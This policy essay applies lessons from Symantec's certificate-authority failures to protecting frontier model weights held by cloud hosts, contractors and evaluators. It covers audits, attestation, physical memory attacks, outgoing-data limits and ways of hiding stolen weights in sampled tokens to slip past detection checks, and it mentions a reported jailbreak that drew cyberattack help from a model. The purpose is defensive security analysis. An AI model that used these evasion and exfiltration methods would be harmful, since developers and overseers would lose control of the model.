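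AI developers have more money at stake in their partners than Symantec did. A cloud company can host a developer's models, sell them and own shares in the developer, and many of its customers want the developer kept away from their data. But a developer also has a stronger reason to guard its weights than Symantec had to watch CrossCert. A bad certificate did Symantec no harm until somebody noticed it, whereas *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in shared data centres, points out that for many AI companies the trained model is the entire product. So developers are more likely than Symantec was to worry about theft, but they have less reason to worry about a partner that misuses a model while paying for it.

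### Copies do not expire

Symantec could revoke CrossCert's certificates within a day, and any that nobody noticed would have expired within 39 months, but nobody can revoke a stolen copy of a model, and it never expires. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests holding weights on special hardware, which would make them much harder to steal and redistribute but would not fully solve the problem.

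Although a copied model loses commercial value as better ones appear, and defences against it may improve, it remains just as able to help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The Symantec lesson applies more strongly to partners with custody of the weights. Symantec could still revoke the certificates when it discovered its mistakes late, but a developer that discovers a theft late can do very little. This difference hardly matters for partners with only query access, because the developer can close an account about as fast as Symantec could switch off a registration authority.

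### There is no log to search

Ayer found CrossCert's certificates because they were in public logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that without such logs, holding the right party accountable for a false certificate would require an outside validator, which is impractical.

Certificate logs work because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so a browser maker can insist that every certificate appear in a log first. A model can run without any outside party accepting it. A developer can require its partners to record every access to the weight files, but the partners usually keep those records themselves, and the records will not include a copy made by bypassing the logging software.

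Sampling also works less well for model weights than for certificates. It can catch a mistake that a partner makes repeatedly, as CrossCert did, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Sampling is still useful for query access, where a partner's misuse may leave many transcripts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It evidently did not count the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, in which the person responsible may have had permission to hold the files. Symantec also had no evidence of bad certificates from its Latin American RAs until it looked. A search for stolen weights may find nothing even if a theft has happened, so the absence of known thefts is even less reassuring than Symantec's clean record was.

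### Governments as gatekeepers

Browser makers could make Symantec's certificates stop working everywhere. They used the same power against Entrust, another large certificate authority, in 2024. No company has that power over AI models, but the US government has begun to act as a partial gatekeeper.

*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the June order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls about two weeks later, after working with the company on what the commerce secretary called "alignment" with US interests.

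The government may also have a say in who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI each used to choose which organisations could use their restricted cybersecurity models. CNBC's sources said in July that the government now had to approve those lists (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House called participation voluntary.

The government can act much faster than the browser makers, who took almost 21 months to finish withdrawing trust from Symantec. But Mozilla published its evidence issue by issue and let Symantec reply, which made its decision easier to check and contest. Government orders also have less reach over weights. The June order stopped people from querying two models, but it could not have disabled a stolen copy. Approving a list of users also does not improve security in the data centre where the model runs.

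AI developers may in future face a more formal gatekeeper. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for states to license private organisations, which would compete to certify that developers meet safety goals set by the state. The obvious objection, as the title suggests, is that developers would choose their own certifiers. That would give them an advantage similar to CrossCert's, which had a say in what its own auditors would examine.

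The browser makers could withdraw trust in careful stages because every user had software that would enforce the decision. With model weights, nobody can repair the damage afterwards, so much of what the browser makers learned about timetables and exemptions is irrelevant. Symantec's earlier mistakes in choosing and monitoring its partners become more important for the same reason.

### Partners stronger than the developer

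Symantec was far bigger than its registration authorities (RAs) and could cut them off in a day. By contrast, AWS could lose any one of the models it hosts more easily than most developers could lose AWS. *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) describes AWS as a $169 billion business with more than a hundred models on its Bedrock service.

The June order may show how much influence a strong partner can have. Wheatley cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary and other officials to say that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. According to the Journal, his warning triggered the crackdown. If so, a company that hosts Claude prompted the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's newest models. CrossCert had no comparable influence over Symantec.

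Jassy may well have been right to call. A partner that tests a model and reports what it finds is a useful check on the developer, and small registration authorities gave Symantec's users no such check.

The comparison is weaker on blame, because Symantec had more power to check on its partners than Anthropic has. Mozilla blamed Symantec for not using powers it had, such as reading the override logs. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic in the same way for not reading logs in a network it cannot enter. It is fairer to ask whether Anthropic should have agreed to terms that keep it out. The developer's main responsibility therefore comes earlier, when it decides what to hand over.

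### Is a cloud giant really like CrossCert?

AWS designs its own security hardware, while Certsuperior lacked even a basic internal firewall. A small company's failures may therefore reveal little about one of the best-defended businesses in the world. Symantec's record supports this doubt, since Google and Apple were the only GeoRoot companies left by April 2017, and nobody had questioned how they ran their CAs.

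A large partner also has more to lose than a small one. In his argument with Habryka, Max Hodak said that stealing Anthropic's weights would almost certainly be a felony, would send executives to prison and permanently damage Microsoft. He also said there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team for attacking its own American customers.

Cloud companies will probably make fewer careless mistakes than Symantec's registration authorities did. But size alone is a poor guide to competence. Aetna and UniCredit were large companies, and Symantec struggled for years to get proper audits from them. Symantec was itself a large security company, and its own staff issued test certificates for google.com. Google and Apple differed in that they ran their certificate authorities well and had audits to show it. A competent partner can also break rules on purpose, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4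 in India without the required approval.

Habryka answered the part about losses with rough numbers. If 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing a competitor's weights would raise Microsoft's chance of having it by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 3 percent of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the theft would pay unless exposure cost the company more than 30 percent of its value (0.03 ÷ 0.10). He also pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the enormous consequences, for what he thought was a smaller prize.

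These numbers are illustrative, and Hodak is probably right that no sensible board would approve a theft. But the calculation depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 2 percent, the theft is a bad bet only if exposure would cost the company more than its entire value. A large company's fear of scandal protects the weights only if a theft would be discovered, and there is no public log to reveal it. Holden Karnofsky, who doubted that executives would approve a theft, made an exception for AI "far beyond today's". He wrote that in late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

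Amazon's losses also do little to deter an individual employee. An engineer paid by a rival or a foreign state to copy the weights does not bear the fall in Amazon's share price, and Amazon has many more engineers than CrossCert had.

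## What rules would the Symantec record suggest for weight access?

A developer has the most power over a partner before it hands over the weights, so if it wants inspections, logs or a way to end the arrangement, it has to get them into the agreement first. Symantec's failures suggest six rules for the agreement, though these are inferences from one company's history, not an established standard.

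| Rule | The failure behind it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| List everyone able to reach the weights, not only those meant to | RAs without the right audit could issue EV certificates, and three did | Outside testers at the partner's premises |
| Let the developer, not the partner, set the audit's scope | CrossCert's audit covered three of the five CAs it could use | The developer, using its own list of machines |
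| Review overrides and exceptions | Symantec did not review the log of flags that CrossCert cleared | The developer's security staff, with an outsider sampling their work |
| Record which party acted | CrossCert's certificates looked like Symantec's own | The developer, from its own records |
| Leave no gaps between audit periods | Certsuperior's second audit covered a single date | Anyone, if the dates are public |
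| Settle in advance how access ends | UniCredit issued a certificate after Symantec told it to stop | The developer and the partner, in a rehearsal |

### How to check them

A cloud host could draw up the list of people able to copy the weights from its login permissions, door passes and maintenance contracts. Habryka and Karnofsky could not agree whether Anthropic's "insiders" numbered in the tens or the thousands, and they could have counted the names on a list like this. With the host's permission, the developer could test the list by having people who are not on it, such as a technician who replaces disks, try to copy the weights. If one succeeds, the list is incomplete. Mozilla applied the same standard to CAs when it judged them on capability rather than intent.

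The developer would give the auditor a list of machines and check that the finished report covers all of them. It should also ask what the auditor did. In its May 2017 plan, which Markham passed on to Mozilla's list, Google warned Symantec that it might have to supply a fuller report describing the auditor's tests and their results. By then Symantec had concluded that its partners' auditors needed "far greater oversight than we previously expected". A developer may prefer a narrow audit because a bad finding could halt a profitable deployment, so someone independent should also see the scope.

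Exceptions occur even at companies that take security seriously. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. A host could automatically send the developer a record of each exception, including who requested it, who approved it and when it ended. Someone outside the developer's sales team should read these records and count them by person and type.

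The developer can encrypt each host's copy of the weights with a different key, so that it is clear which party acted. A watermark in each copy might also help trace a leak. The first audit period should begin the day the weights arrive, much as Google required the Managed CA's first audit to include the creation of its keys.

The developer and host can rehearse ending access with an old model that nobody would mind losing. They would cut off access, time how long it takes for the last machine to stop running the model, and search the backups for forgotten copies.

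### Encrypted weights and attested hardware

All of these checks need the partner's cooperation. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is using it, could reduce how much the developer has to take on trust. *AI Security Priorities* ranks it fourth in importance on its research agenda. It could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the host the encrypted file, but keeps the key on its own server.
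2. The host starts a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts its memory, and the host's operating system does not have the key to that memory.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. The graphics chips that will run the model supply a signed report of their own. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the signatures, which lead back to the chip makers in much the same way as a website's certificate leads back to a CA. It also compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
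5. If everything matches, the server releases the key to that machine, which decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

*Amulet* (2025), a paper on models that run on users' own devices, describes a similar sequence.

Hosts would be reluctant to use this protection if it made models much slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. With careful configuration, the protection reduced the model's output by about 1 to 3 percent. The loss was 30 to 40 percent with standard software, and 10 to 13 percent in training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure, though they report that Nvidia found much the same. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

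### What attestation cannot show

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chip maker's version of the technology, explains that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." If the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, the signed report will not show it. Someone has to examine the software first, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

The developer must also trust whoever has physical possession of the machine not to attack its hardware. In most clouds, the same company runs the software and owns the building. The primer notes that the design treats this company as untrusted when it runs the software but as trusted when it houses the machine.

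*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot, and exploits the fact that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way. Preventing this would require changes to the processor itself, and the paper considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

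These attacks also threaten weights on a graphics chip. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and that commercial chip makers do not promise to resist physical attacks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that chip makers have tended to accept weaker physical protection in return for speed.

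*TEE Anchor* notes that a well-guarded data centre makes such attacks harder. Guards help against a burglar, but not if the host's executives order the theft, because the guards work for them. Attestation is therefore most useful against hackers and dishonest administrators, and least useful against theft ordered by executives, which is the case that worried Habryka.

The problem is worse when the partner owns the hardware and keeps it on its own premises. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product that runs Google's Gemini model in protected virtual machines on a customer's own computers. Google allows only hardware configurations it has certified. Certification can establish that the customer has the right kind of machine, but it can't prevent the customer from physically accessing the memory slots.

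A host can also offer a contract and a mathematical proof as assurances. In slides for a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) explains that its service terms restrict what its operators can access, which makes the restriction legally binding. AWS also describes a proof that its isolation software prevents information from flowing between virtual machines without authorisation. The contract would give a developer grounds to sue after a theft. The proof is stronger evidence than a promise, but it covers the software, so a developer would still have to trust AWS with the hardware. An outside expert could repeat the proof if AWS supplied the materials, and attestation could then help confirm that the machines run the version covered by the proof.

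### Limits on outgoing data

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This holds however a thief breaks in, provided the limit covers every way out, including disks that people carry.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it works even if nobody notices the theft. Their document, written with help from security staff at AI companies, is an early draft of a standard for resisting the most capable state attackers. They assume the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. This is easier to achieve on the network they have in mind, which has no outside connections and serves only the developer's own work, than at a cloud host with millions of customers.

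Suppose a host sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. It needs a connection that carries about 4 megabytes a second, which could transmit a 2-terabyte file of weights in less than six days. A thief who used only 1 percent of the connection to avoid attention would need about 19 months.

The host could tighten the limit by compressing its outputs, since text compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests that the most capable model could give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. That would make theft much slower, but customers might not get the quality they were paying for.

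*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only in reply to an incoming request. A thief who controls the server could still hide data inside genuine replies. A model chooses each token partly at random, and the thief could make those choices encode pieces of the weights. To catch this, a checker can rerun the request with the same random numbers and look for tokens the model should not have produced.

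*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested such a check on four models. The check quickly caught simulated thieves who ignored the random numbers. Some who accounted for them went undetected for 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

At 0.03 bits per token, the hypothetical host above would take about 17 years to leak its 2 terabytes of weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into roughly 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers, and a thief who had already stolen the encrypted file would need only the key. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect the weights much better than they protect the key.

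### Approvals and access logs

Anthropic already requires a second person to approve an employee's access to weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this kind of rule with cryptography, by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. At a cloud host, one of the two people should work for the developer, so that the host's executives could put pressure on only one of them.

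Under this rule, an engineer repairing a broken service at three in the morning might have to wake somebody at another company, and approvers who are woken often enough may start approving requests without reading them. The approvals also can't show whether the engineer's stated reason was true, and they don't stop a person who reaches the weights by another route.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change old entries unnoticed. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also alter every later one. If the host sends the developer the latest fingerprint every hour, the host cannot change the earlier record without the developer finding out. DigiNotar had no such protection when an intruder took over the servers that held its logs.

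The host's log can still omit things, but the developer can find some omissions by comparing it with its own server's record of released keys. If the server has released 412 keys and the host has logged only 400 machine starts, twelve starts are missing. But someone who reads the weights through a device in a memory slot would leave no entry in either record.

### What strict rules could cost evaluators

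Rules designed for cloud hosts could do serious harm if developers applied them to evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study published in May, examined this problem. It drew on three online workshops held in late 2025 and on 39 experts, including AI company staff, evaluators and security specialists. It found that developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

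The study identifies seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

A matrix rates these risks as low, medium or high for each type of access. The study's summary refers to six types and its main text to seven, while the matrix has eight rows. Querying a model is rated high for bypassing safeguards but medium for theft, because a thief would have to train an imitation on the model's answers. Reading the model's internals is rated high for theft, and being able to change them is the most dangerous type of access overall.

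The paper calls its ratings indicative. They are based on published research, known incidents and the experts' views, so the matrix is a reasonable guide to what to worry about first but does not measure how often anything goes wrong.

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for six of the seven risks. They have no separate entry for manipulation of the model, although they rate the power to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access. To prevent theft, they recommend protected hardware, a working environment that data cannot leave, and a review of session logs. They also recommend that credentials expire automatically so that nobody's access lingers. They make the developer responsible for every technical control, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for most of the others. The evaluator is not solely responsible for any control.

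Google, which supported the project, develops frontier models and so has an interest in how much access developers must give. The study warns against blanket restrictions and proposes legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith, so it does not read like an argument for secrecy. But it leaves all the technical controls with the developer, which a developer might welcome. The study does not cover access by government regulators or law enforcement, so it offers little help with the EU's AI Office or a military deployment.

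Some of the proposed controls would place little burden on an evaluator. An account that expires at the end of a test, for example, does not make the test worse. But a small organisation might struggle with the staff screening and security assessment required before it starts work. A developer that reviewed the pattern of an evaluator's queries could also learn what the evaluator was looking for.

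When a developer has a host audited, the developer should set the scope, because it relies on the result. When an evaluator examines the developer, the developer is the one being audited, as CrossCert was, and should not decide what gets examined. It can reasonably set conditions on how the evaluator handles the model, but the evaluator should choose the questions.

### A developer with four partners

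A hypothetical developer gives four partners access to its newest model, which fills 2 terabytes. Host A runs the model on attested hardware, gets its keys from the developer's server and has agreed to inspections. Host B uses its own software and keys, and offers only its yearly audit report. A defence contractor runs a third copy on a classified network. The fourth partner, a small non-profit evaluator, queries the model for six weeks and spends three days studying its internals on the developer's machines.

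| Rule | Host A | Host B | Classified deployment | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List who can reach the weights | Yes, and testers can try to prove the list wrong | Only on the host's word | No, the names may be secret | Yes, the developer runs the machines |
| Developer sets audit scope | Yes | No | No | For security only |
| Review exceptions | Yes | Only those the host reports | No | Yes |
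| Record who acted | Yes, except for physical attacks | Partly, if a leaked copy carries a watermark | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, through named accounts |
| No gaps between audits | Yes | The developer can check the dates but not the coverage | Only the government can check | Yes, logs cover all six weeks |
| Agree how access ends | Yes, by withholding keys | A promise to delete | A promise to delete | Yes, by closing accounts |

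Suppose the developer falls out with Host A, and the developer's server stops issuing keys to Host A at noon on Monday. Each key lasts 24 hours, and the approved software erases the weights from memory when it can't get a new one, so every machine running that software stops by noon on Tuesday. The developer still can't rule out that someone tampered with the hardware and stole the weights earlier.

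With Host B, the developer can only send a letter and wait for a reply. It could insist on the same terms as Host A's, or withhold its newest model and let Host B sell an older one whose theft would matter less. The developer may do neither if Host B brings in a large share of its revenue.

The classified deployment fails most of the rules, but its weights are not necessarily the least safe. A network with no outside connection makes remote theft much harder, and Thiergart and colleagues borrow many of their building requirements from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret material. However, the developer cannot confirm any of this. A government inspector with the necessary clearance, who did not answer to the people running the model, could check the list, the exceptions and the deletion and tell the developer only whether each had passed. The developer would then rely on the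 inspector's word instead of the contractor's.

The evaluator can meet every rule appropriate to it because the weights never leave the developer's machines. Requiring it to build its own secure data centre would not make the weights any safer, and might leave nobody to check the developer's claims about the model.
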